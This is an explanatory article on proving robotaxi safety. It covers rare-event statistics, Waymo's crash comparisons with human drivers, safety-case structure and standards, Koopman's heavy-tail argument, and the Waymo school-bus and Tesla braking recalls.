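For a rare situation, the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. To show that its cars fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 rolling roadblocks, an operator would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If its cars meet one every million miles, they would have to drive 3 billion miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It added about 100 million miles in the first half of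 2026. At that pace, 3 billion miles would take about 15 years.

Its miles so far would include about 271 such roadblocks. Handling them all without failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.1%.

### How many kinds of oddity are still to come?

Unlike the rule of three, which applies to an event that someone has already named, the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events, and 120 of them are the only example of their kind, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12%.

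To see why, take one record out of the log at random and pretend it has just arrived. It would be new if no other record in the log was of the same kind, which is true of 120 records out of 1,000.

If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and logs an oddity every 10,000 miles, it will log 400 a week. At first, about 48 of those will be of new kinds, and if the cars mishandle one new kind in 50, that is about one failure a week. The share of new kinds falls as the log grows, though it may take a long time to get close to zero.

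How people group the records in a driving log heavily affects what it can show about rare situations. If sofas, ladders and mattresses all count as "object on the road", few records will be the only one of their kind, but many will be if each counts separately. For safety, two unusual situations should be grouped together only if the car would respond to them in the same way, which is hard to know with a learned planner.

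The log must also represent the conditions the cars will meet next, so the estimate fails when a service expands from a city without snow to one with it. Repeated records also distort the estimate. If seven cars record the same closed lane, closed lanes seem more common than they are.

Real collections of rare scenes don't meet these requirements well. Huang and colleagues built their dataset by having an AI model rate the difficulty of 30-second clips from Motional's driving logs from 1 to 10 and assign each clip a type from a fixed list. Experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed about 82% of them. An unusual feature qualified only if it changed how the car drove, for example by making it brake or change lanes.

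Those rules are sensible for collecting training data, but a fixed list of types can't show how many types are missing. The experts' check also measures only how many ordinary clips the model wrongly selected, not how many unusual ones it overlooked. A clip of a car driving past a hazard without reacting might not qualify, although that is the most important case for safety.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human average

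Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers its driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and counts them regardless of fault. The human crash rates come from police records for the same areas and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report.

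| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

These intervals are based on Waymo's totals, which work out at about 3, 80 and 183 crashes, and don't include any uncertainty in the human rates. The real uncertainty is larger, partly because the share of unreported crashes varies between cities.

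The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the 159 crashes that met or might have met that standard, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%) than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

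Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of that gap. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

Some types of crash were too rare to judge. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Over more than five times as many miles, Waymo now counts 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 it would expect at the human rate. The two studies define crashes differently, but the change shows that even for a fairly common type of crash, it can take a long time to get a clear comparison with human drivers.

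Fatal crashes were rarer still. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles. At the average human rate, a fleet driving that distance would be expected to have about one fatal crash, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

Using insurance claims avoids the problem with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively. Waymo did this research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it was not independent.

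IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so other companies' crash rates are unknown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all companies that report driverless crashes by comparing the share of each crash type, which requires no mileage. But a low share of junction crashes could mean either that a fleet has few of them or that it has more crashes of other kinds.

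Critics also object to comparing self-driving cars with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating it doesn't make a service "safe". Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for them in the same way.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by a similar amount, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Another limitation is that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

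There is strong evidence that Waymo's service has crashed less than the human average. Three methods with different weaknesses lead to the same conclusion, one of the studies is independent, and the differences are large. However, this conclusion applies only to the places and roads in the data.

### How a safer fleet can keep failing at one thing

A low average crash rate is weak evidence of safety in rare situations, because they make up so little of the driving. In the IIHS figures, the fleet had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Suppose every car also met a new hazard once in a million miles, and human drivers crashed in one of every 1,000 encounters while the fleet crashed in half of them. The fleet's rate would rise to 1.78, still 56% below the human rate, even though its cars would be 500 times as likely to crash in that situation.

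Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many of the challenges that people meet in a lifetime of driving. The argument is convincing for Waymo's own examples, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light, because a large fleet meets those regularly. It is much less convincing for a hazard that turns up once in a million miles.

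Many failures don't appear in crash statistics because they don't cause a collision. Waymo says no collisions occurred when its cars entered closed freeway lanes or illegally passed school buses. Even a crash in those freeway lanes would not have counted, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

A better measure for a known hazard is the number of failures per encounter. If cars encounter 10,000 closed lanes and enter 11, the failure rate is 0.11%, which regulators can compare with the rate for human drivers or for an earlier release. To calculate this rate, the company also has to count the encounters that went well, and the method works only for hazards that someone has thought to count.

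### Why old miles count for less after an update

Many software versions drove Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The company pools the miles because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare, and it notes that recent miles make up a large share. Pooling is a fair way to judge whether the service so far has been safer than human drivers, but it cannot show that the current version is as safe as earlier ones.

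If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks and drove 4 million miles a week, each release would cover 24 million miles. If a release had no serious-injury crashes in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.125 per million miles for its rate of such crashes. That limit is below the human rate of 0.21 but about 11 times Waymo's pooled rate. For fatal crashes, the limit would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, nearly six times the human rate in the IIHS data.

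A pooled average can also hide a bad release. A release that doubled the rate of injury crashes would cause about 32 in its six weeks instead of 16. Adding those crashes to the earlier total would lower Waymo's advantage over human drivers only from 82% to 81%. Injury crashes are common enough that engineers who looked at the release separately would probably notice the increase.

A change in a rare situation is much harder to notice. If each car meets a certain hazard once in a million miles, the fleet will meet it about 24 times during the release. If the update raises the failure rate in that situation from 1% to 5%, there is still a 29% chance that all 24 encounters go well. The count then starts again with the next release.

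Miles driven with an earlier version of the software keep some value as evidence if the new version behaves like the old one. Insurers face a similar problem when they set prices from past claims, and they call the weight they give those claims "credibility". After a planner is retrained, the right weight for its earlier miles is hard to choose because engineers cannot list every situation in which its behaviour has changed.

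Developers can run recordings of earlier drives through new software to test it on real scenes, including rare ones. But as soon as the new version drives differently from the car in the recording, the simulator must predict how other road users would have responded, so the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

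## How can a safety case cover situations nobody foresaw?

Tests and driven miles reveal little about any one rare situation, and nothing directly about a situation that nobody has thought of. A developer who wants to run driverless cars must therefore argue that they will be safe enough without this evidence. The developer cannot list the unforeseen situations, so the argument relies on general claims that they are rare, that the car does something safe when it meets one, and that the company finds out quickly. All of these claims can be tested, and each has weak points.

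### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this robotaxi service is acceptably safe in this city". Developers split it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with test results, calculations or inspection records. They also explain why the smaller claims together make the larger one true. This argument holds only under stated assumptions, for example about the weather or the condition of the brakes.

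Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that the top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". This goal allows some risk, so somebody still has to decide how much is reasonable.

The University of York publishes a widely applicable safety case template, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). It splits the top claim into two parts, that the system is safe inside the conditions its designers defined and that it remains safe if it ends up outside them. The template also marks places where the developer must justify confidence in the argument itself. One of these is the list of hazardous scenarios, since a company may show that it has dealt with all 400 hazards on its list and still be wrong about safety because the list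 left one out.

### A power line across the street

In March 2023 a storm brought down overhead lines in San Francisco. ABC7 News reported that two Cruise robotaxis drove through yellow caution tape and onto the fallen lines. CleanTechnica's *5 Weird Places Robotaxis Are Driving In San Francisco* (2023) quotes a San Francisco Chronicle report that one Cruise car caught an overhead bus wire and dragged it along the rest of the block. Staff had to back the car up half a block to release the tension in the wire. The city's transport agency had already cut the power, the cars were empty and nobody was hurt.

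A small safety case for this hazard might have this top claim: "If a power line has fallen across a street in the service area, the car exposes nobody to an unreasonable risk from it." Suppose the case covers streets with a 25 mph limit, in rain but not snow. The company wants its cars to stop 10 metres short of a line, because the ground near a live line can be dangerous too.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
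|---|---|---|
| **Notice:** the car detects the line from at least 28 metres away | Track trials with dead cables of several thicknesses, lying and hanging, by day, at night and in rain | A car passes a fallen line without reacting, or reacts only at 15 metres |
| **Stop:** the car stops at least 10 metres short and stays there | Braking tests on wet roads; closed-loop simulation | A car stops 4 metres away, or stops correctly and then creeps forward |
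| **Get help:** within two minutes, a remote agent recognises the line, tells passengers what to do and alerts the power company | Timed drills; records of real requests | Requests wait ten minutes, or an agent tells the car to drive on |

At 25 mph, a car covers about 5.6 metres in a half-second response time and needs another 12.7 metres to stop on wet asphalt. Adding the 10-metre gap gives the 28 metres. If the detection team could promise only 20 metres, both teams might pass their own tests and the top claim would still be false.

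The 28-metre detection target is hard to meet. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 5 centimetres apart at that distance, so a single scan could miss a hanging cable 2 centimetres thick. The spacing narrows to 2 centimetres only at about 11 metres, which is too late. The safety case therefore needs evidence that cameras, or several scans combined, can detect the cable at 28 metres.

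The argument can fail even if all three sub-claims are true. Suppose the car notices the line, stops 10 metres away and asks for help, but a passenger gets out after 30 seconds and walks towards the line. The test results were all correct, but the company had assumed that passengers would stay inside. It now needs another sub-claim about what the car tells them while they wait.

A service's overall record of getting help to cars in time can overstate how well it handles fallen power lines. Lines tend to fall in storms, when many cars need help at once and the mobile network may be down. Suppose help arrives in time for 99% of requests on ordinary days but only 60% in storms, and that 90% of fallen lines come down in storms. The success rate for fallen lines is then about 64%, even if the overall rate is nearly 99%. This kind of overload happened in San Francisco's December 2025 power cut,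 when Waymo suspended its service, according to InsideEVs' *When The Power Went Out In San Francisco, So Did Waymo’s Robotaxis*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes an earlier mass stranding that was attributed to a concert overloading the phone network, although the cars were on a different street.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The Cruise cars may have had no broken parts. A car can cause harm while working as its engineers built it, because its sensors are too weak for the task or because nobody specified what it should do. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of harm. This first edition is still current, though ISO began studying a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

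The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: the car passes a parked van, as it did in tests | Area 4: the car would cope with an odd scene that nobody has thought of |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: tests show that the car sometimes misses thin cables | Area 3: the car would miss thin cables, but nobody has checked |

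The areas describe one version of one system. A fallen cable can be in Area 3 for one company's system and in Area 1 for another's, and a software update can move it from Area 1 back to Area 3.

A developer tries to shrink Area 3 by finding the scenarios in it. Engineers can examine conditions that might trigger a failure, such as thin objects, glare or wet reflections, alone and in combination. They can also search by driving and by randomly varying simulated scenes. If they discover that the car fails to detect cables, that scenario moves to Area 2. A successful repair then moves it to Area 1. Alternatively, the company can keep its cars off the road in storms, which removes most such scenes from the operational design domain (ODD).

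Developers can't directly measure what is left in Area 3, so they look at how often they still find new scenarios. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to release software. One concerns scenarios with a high potential for injury and includes a judgement of how well Waymo is reducing the unknown ones. The suggested evidence is the rate at which the company discovers new ones.

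If the rate of discoveries falls from ten per million miles to one, there may be little left to find, or the cars may be covering the same streets in the same weather. The developer can distinguish between these explanations by changing the search, for example by testing in another season or hiring outsiders to invent scenes. If discoveries then jump, Area 3 was larger than it seemed.

Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, uses a statistical method in which missing evidence counts against the system. This gives its engineers a reason to explore neglected conditions instead of repeating tests they expect to pass. But evidence can only count as missing for conditions that someone has thought of.

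Koopman and Widen make a more basic criticism of ISO 21448. The standard allows for gaps in specifications that developers will find by trial, but it assumes developers can make the specifications complete enough before deployment. Whether they can depends on how many rare hazards there are.

### What the newer standards add for learned components

Three other documents and a companion guide address parts of the problem that ISO 21448 leaves open. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, now in its third edition (2023), is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. It calls for a safety case for the whole system, including the reliability of machine learning. Koopman, who helped write the standard, and Widen note that its long lists of prompts push developers to consider exceptional conditions they might otherwise overlook. The standard also recommends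 adding up all the risks, because a hundred hazards that are each acceptable alone can be too dangerous together. Its weakness is that whoever writes the safety case has latitude to define "safe".

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in production vehicles and describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety claim. It concentrates on machine learning but, according to ISO, does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) gives a worked example that applies the standard to a learned object detector.

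York's SACE, whose version 1.1 appeared in July 2026, covers the whole vehicle. A companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), covers the learned components. The York review of out-of-distribution detection describes the kind of work involved. Engineers first derive a component's safety requirements from the hazards it could contribute to. They then justify the training data, keep separate data for verification, and have independent testers check the model before deployment.

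SACE's most useful requirement for unforeseen situations is a separate argument about operation outside the defined conditions. One of its examples is a car that encounters an unforeseeable flash flood. The developer has to show that the car recognises when it is leaving the defined conditions, makes the transition safely and has a strategy for minimising risk while outside them. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis can include only those features of the outside world "which can be imagined".

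None of these methods fully solves the problem of tracing a requirement into a trained network. In ordinary safety engineering, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "stop at least 10 metres short of a fallen cable" through the design to particular lines of code and their tests. SACE requires such links at every level of the design. The engineer cannot trace the requirement into a network's weights, because no particular weights correspond to cables, and can point only to the training images that contain cables and to the test results.

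Koopman stated in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that machine learning has no requirements and offers no insight into its design. For a learned planner, he proposed making a simple, conventional checker responsible for safety. For learned perception, his diagram of validation methods showed only three question marks. Current methods set statistical requirements for perception, such as detecting 99% of cables above a certain thickness from 28 metres. Engineers can test whether a system meets such a requirement, but the result applies only to cables and conditions like those in the test.

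### The general argument

A developer cannot write a separate case like the fallen-line example for every hazard, least of all for the ones nobody has listed. The argument for those usually has four premises:

1. The car handles the known hazards.
2. Hazards that are new to the developer are rare.
3. When the car meets a new hazard, it degrades safely, for example by slowing down or stopping.
4. Monitoring finds new hazards before they do much harm.

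If all four premises hold, the remaining risk may be acceptable. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets a new hazard once every million miles, or four times a week. If the cars degrade safely in 95% of these encounters, they fail to do so about once every five weeks. A fleet with five times as many of the same cars would fail about once a week. The safety case therefore weakens as the fleet grows, unless the premises improve too.

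Miller (2026) reported the June recall of Waymo's cars in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the recall, which refuted the claim that they handled this known hazard. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives another example, a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad habits hard to train away. Whatever the cause, releasing a repair is poor evidence that the car now handles a hazard. The failure rate per encounter after the repair would be better evidence.

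### Rare one by one, common together

Koopman's heavy-tail objection is to the premise that new hazards are rare. If the long tail contains enough kinds of hazard, the car will keep meeting new ones. He illustrated this in 2018 with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds.

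| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the repairs | Far longer, as almost none remain | 1.01 million miles |

In the world with many kinds, the car is hardly any safer after the developer has repaired about a thousand faults. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that if the real world is like this, driving until something fails and then fixing it may never be enough. The cars would also need to detect when something is new to them and stay safe despite the uncertainty.

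The calculation assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise, but a model retrained on fallen cables might also learn to avoid ropes and hoses. If every repair removed 50 kinds, with no overlap, a thousand repairs would remove half of the 100,000, and the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles. That improvement is worthwhile but far smaller than the one in the other world. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that repairs fail or cause new faults.

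Nobody has shown whether real roads produce a few kinds of surprise that keep recurring or many kinds that rarely do, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. An operator could look for evidence by counting the repeats in its records. Among a thousand surprises, nearly all would be repeats if there were 100 equally likely kinds, but only about five pairs would match if there were 100,000. Waymo's measure of how often it discovers new high-injury scenarios could provide such evidence, but the published criteria don't include any results.

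Koopman now thinks that training will take at least a decade to cover enough rare cases, if it ever can. He argues that companies have already conceded this by employing remote assistants to handle what their software cannot. That slightly overstates what the companies have conceded, since a company might use assistants only until training improves. But because today's services use these assistants, their safety case depends on people as well as software.

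### When stopping is not enough

The premise that the car degrades safely holds only if the car detects that it is in trouble and then responds in a way that reduces the danger. A car that drives onto a fallen cable without detecting a problem never uses its fallback.

Stopping can also move the risk to other people. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars became stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November 2026, causing traffic jams, and that the company paused its service in the city. A developer who counts only collisions might record such an event as a success. The city's fire department had earlier listed 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Koopman and Widen note that none definitively led to an injury, but delaying a fire engine is dangerous even when the patient survives.

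They want definitions of safety to include losses like these. Waymo's criteria partly do this by comparing improper stops, slow driving and strandings, including delays to other vehicles, with target rates. But an average rate doesn't show whether many cars fail at once. Crews can collect 300 cars one at a time if the strandings are spread over a year, but if all 300 are stranded in the same storm, they can block the streets that rescuers need.

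Koopman lists four conditions for remote assistance to work as a fallback. The car has to know when to ask, and the assistant has to understand the scene, which may require reviewing what happened before the request. The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Finally, the company must keep assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often has no way to catch them. At the fallen line, a camera image may show the cable but not whether it is live. The assistant should therefore treat it as live until the power company says otherwise, however long the car has to wait.

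### Measurements that show when an assumption has failed

The premise about monitoring depends on someone watching the right things. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim or assumption in the safety case, with a threshold set in advance. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that part of the case is no longer valid, even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo uses the term more broadly, for performance measures that it compares with targets before and after a release.

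The fallen-line case could have these indicators:

| Claim or assumption | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wet roads give enough grip | Hard stops in rain that take longer than the calculation allows | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| Cars seldom meet a fallen line | Encounters per week outside storms | 3 or more |
| Help arrives in two minutes | Share of requests answered in time, with storm days counted separately | Below 99% |
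| Cars notice fallen lines | Fallen lines in the power company's records that a car passed without reacting | Any |

Suppose the safety case assumes one encounter per 10 million miles outside storms. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would then average 0.4 encounters a week, with about a 0.8% chance of three or more. The threshold is set at three because that many in one week would be a good reason to doubt the assumption. Storms need a separate count because many lines fall at once.

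The measure of how well cars detect power lines relies on the power company's records, because a car cannot log a line it never detected. Comparing those records with the cars' logs would reveal even a harmless miss, such as a car driving over a dead cable at night.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company has to work out what the false assumption affects. If wet roads give less grip than expected, the 28-metre detection distance is too short, and so are the distances for every other obstacle. Lowering the car's speed in rain would be quicker than retraining the detector.

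Most indicators cover only assumptions that someone wrote down. A few general ones can help reveal problems nobody foresaw, such as contact with any object the car did not identify, or requests for help that fit no existing category. Through its field-safety programme, Waymo looks broadly for new sources of risk and can suspend all or part of its service. It also releases software gradually and caps the fleet's mileage, so a fault has fewer chances to do harm before someone notices it.

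Monitoring is most useful for hazards that recur, because the company can act before other cars make the same mistake. But in Koopman's scenario with 100,000 kinds of surprise, most of the kinds that appear in a billion miles appear only once. Finding these afterwards prevents hardly anything, so safety depends on how well the car copes at the first encounter when it cannot operate normally. A safety case therefore cannot rely on monitoring to make up for a heavy tail of rare hazards.

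### Who looks for the flaws?

The people who write a safety case usually want the product to be released, so they may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. Favarò and colleagues, writing for Waymo in 2023, acknowledge this concern and credit it to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who warned that companies tend to build such cases afterwards and include only the favourable facts. A team with confirmation bias might test the car on 500 cables in plain view and never try one hidden by wet leaves.

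In Waymo's published reply, a separate team of safety specialists writes the case and looks for "epistemic defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt a claim. The people responsible for each test method check that the case describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. A senior committee then recommends whether to release the software, and a Safety Board decides. This is better than letting engineers approve their own work, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

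The company also argues that its case does not depend on any one kind of evidence. Its twelve criteria include simulated conflicts, predicted crash rates, traffic law, cybersecurity and monitoring in service, and one method may reveal a weakness that another misses. This is a strong answer to objections about relying on a single test or average, but a weaker one to concerns about hazards that no one at the company has imagined, since all the methods may leave out the same thing. Favarò and colleagues accept that nobody can yet combine the different risks into a single number, so the final decision involves judgement. Their 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the criteria are.

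The testing company TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's safety-case programme and its remote assistance. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching remote assistance. They confirmed that the safety-case programme follows an industry guide and meets the requirements of ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. This is useful independent evidence that Waymo has a process and follows it. Waymo reports no finding on how safe the cars are, or on whether particular claims in the safety case are true.

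Two months after that announcement, the remote agent in the Austin school-bus incident gave a wrong answer. This does not contradict the audit, because an agent can make a mistake while following a good procedure. But a claim that remote help makes the car safe needs evidence of how often agents are wrong, which an audit of procedures cannot provide.

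## How can an update change behaviour that was already tested?

A safety case covers one version of a car's software, and the next version may drive differently in situations where its developers intended no change. An update can break something that used to work even if engineers don't change the code responsible for it. Testing before release finds many such faults but is least likely to find those that appear only in rare situations. Waymo's recall over school buses shows how such a fault can occur in a driverless fleet.

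### The school-bus recall

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the bus has finished loading. Waymo's cars have an older feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

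| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations for this behaviour |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a hotfix, an urgent repair outside the normal release schedule |
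| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo's own monitoring found the first event, which did not lead to a citation, but the last car was not repaired until eight weeks after that event. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks, though not all on the faulty release. Waymo reported no collisions.

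The hotfix made staying still for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. This is more reliable than correcting the forecast alone, because another bad forecast should no longer make the car move. The hotfix also changed other behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell from later results which change had which effect.

### Violations after the repair

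Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers to Waymo, lists 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. The district counted the violations itself, using cameras on its buses. Five happened after 5 November, by which time Waymo had told the district that updates were in place, and the lawyers concluded that the updates were not working.

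Those five are weaker evidence than they seem, because some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, all 19 took place between 19 August and 14 November, so the last five happened while Waymo was still installing the hotfix.

The later violations are harder to explain. The district reported another on 1 December, two weeks after every car had the hotfix, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times in Texas* (2025). That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed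 the test. The total had reached 24 by mid-January.

A test session of 200 encounters is unlikely to expose a rare fault. If a car fails in one of every 1,000 encounters, there is an 82% chance that it will handle all 200 without failing.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January, a car stopped correctly for a bus and passed it only after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. Hafezizadeh also says that some cars did not stop at all, which is not the fault Waymo described in its recall. There may have been several faults, and the hotfix may have corrected only one.

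In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the hotfix was fully installed. The total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

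Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so perhaps 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars made 24 in that length of time, or about 0.7% of the total. They were worse than the average driver if they made up less than 0.7% of the traffic that met those buses. Koopman's rough estimate is that they were ten times worse, which would be right if their share of that traffic was about 0.07%. I have no published figure for that share.

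Koopman also asks whether the failures were old or new. If they were new, miles driven on earlier software did not predict them. According to Waymo's filing, the recalled fault was new with the August release. The fleet had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 without any sign of it.

### New inputs for an old component

The priority-vehicle feature had worked without this problem until its inputs changed. Suppose that it moves the car whenever the forecast gives at least a 50% chance that a bus wants to get past. The old forecaster gives a loading school bus 20%, and the new one gives it 60%. The new forecaster may still be better overall, for example at spotting city buses that are about to pull out. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published the real ones.)

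Engineers will get the same results as before if they test the feature alone with forecasts recorded from the old version, and they may see an improvement if they test the forecaster alone. To find the fault, they have to run both together for long enough for it to appear. A simulated test that ends once the car has stopped for the bus would pass, even though the car would have driven on ten seconds later.

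A similar fault appeared in October 2021, when Tesla sent a new test version of Full Self-Driving to customers who were supervising it from the driver's seat. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla explained that the update disrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of them had been asleep. The neural networks on that chip then ran less regularly and could estimate negative speeds for other vehicles, which led to false collision warnings and sudden braking. In that account, Tesla did not attribute the fault to anything the networks had learned.

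Tesla released the update late on a Saturday, and complaints arrived the next morning. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. It released a corrected version on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and there were 39 customer reports and no known crashes.

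Tesla's internal tests had caught a fault in left turns at traffic lights the day before, and the company delayed the release. Elon Musk, quoted by Gadgets 360 (2021), said it was impossible to test all hardware configurations in all conditions internally. The braking fault required a particular sequence of events, so a test car that never entered sleep in that mode would not have shown it.

Tesla also learned of the fault quickly because drivers notice when their car brakes for no reason. When an empty robotaxi wrongly passes a school bus, nobody is aboard to report it.

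### Forgetting

Retraining can damage old skills because a network stores all of them in the same weights. When developers train it on roadworks, the adjustments that improve its driving around them can also change how it responds to pedestrians. If the new training data contain few pedestrians, the training does little to correct that change.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, measured this with two research planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They treated one version of each as deployed, then trained it further on seven groups of real driving records in sequence. The planners drove 56 simulated scenarios in closed loop. To pass, a planner had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make reasonable progress. The deployed PlanTF passed 32 scenarios, and the deployed Diffusion Planner passed 48.

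The researchers compared four ways to update the model. The first retrained all the weights. The second froze them and trained small added layers called adapters. The third used adapters with replay, which mixes in stored examples from earlier groups. The fourth used adapters with projection, which steers each training step away from changes likely to disturb what the model learned from earlier groups.

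| Update | PlanTF: score (0 to 1) | PlanTF: newly failed / newly passed | Diffusion Planner: score (0 to 1) | Diffusion Planner: newly failed / newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed version) | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| All weights | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

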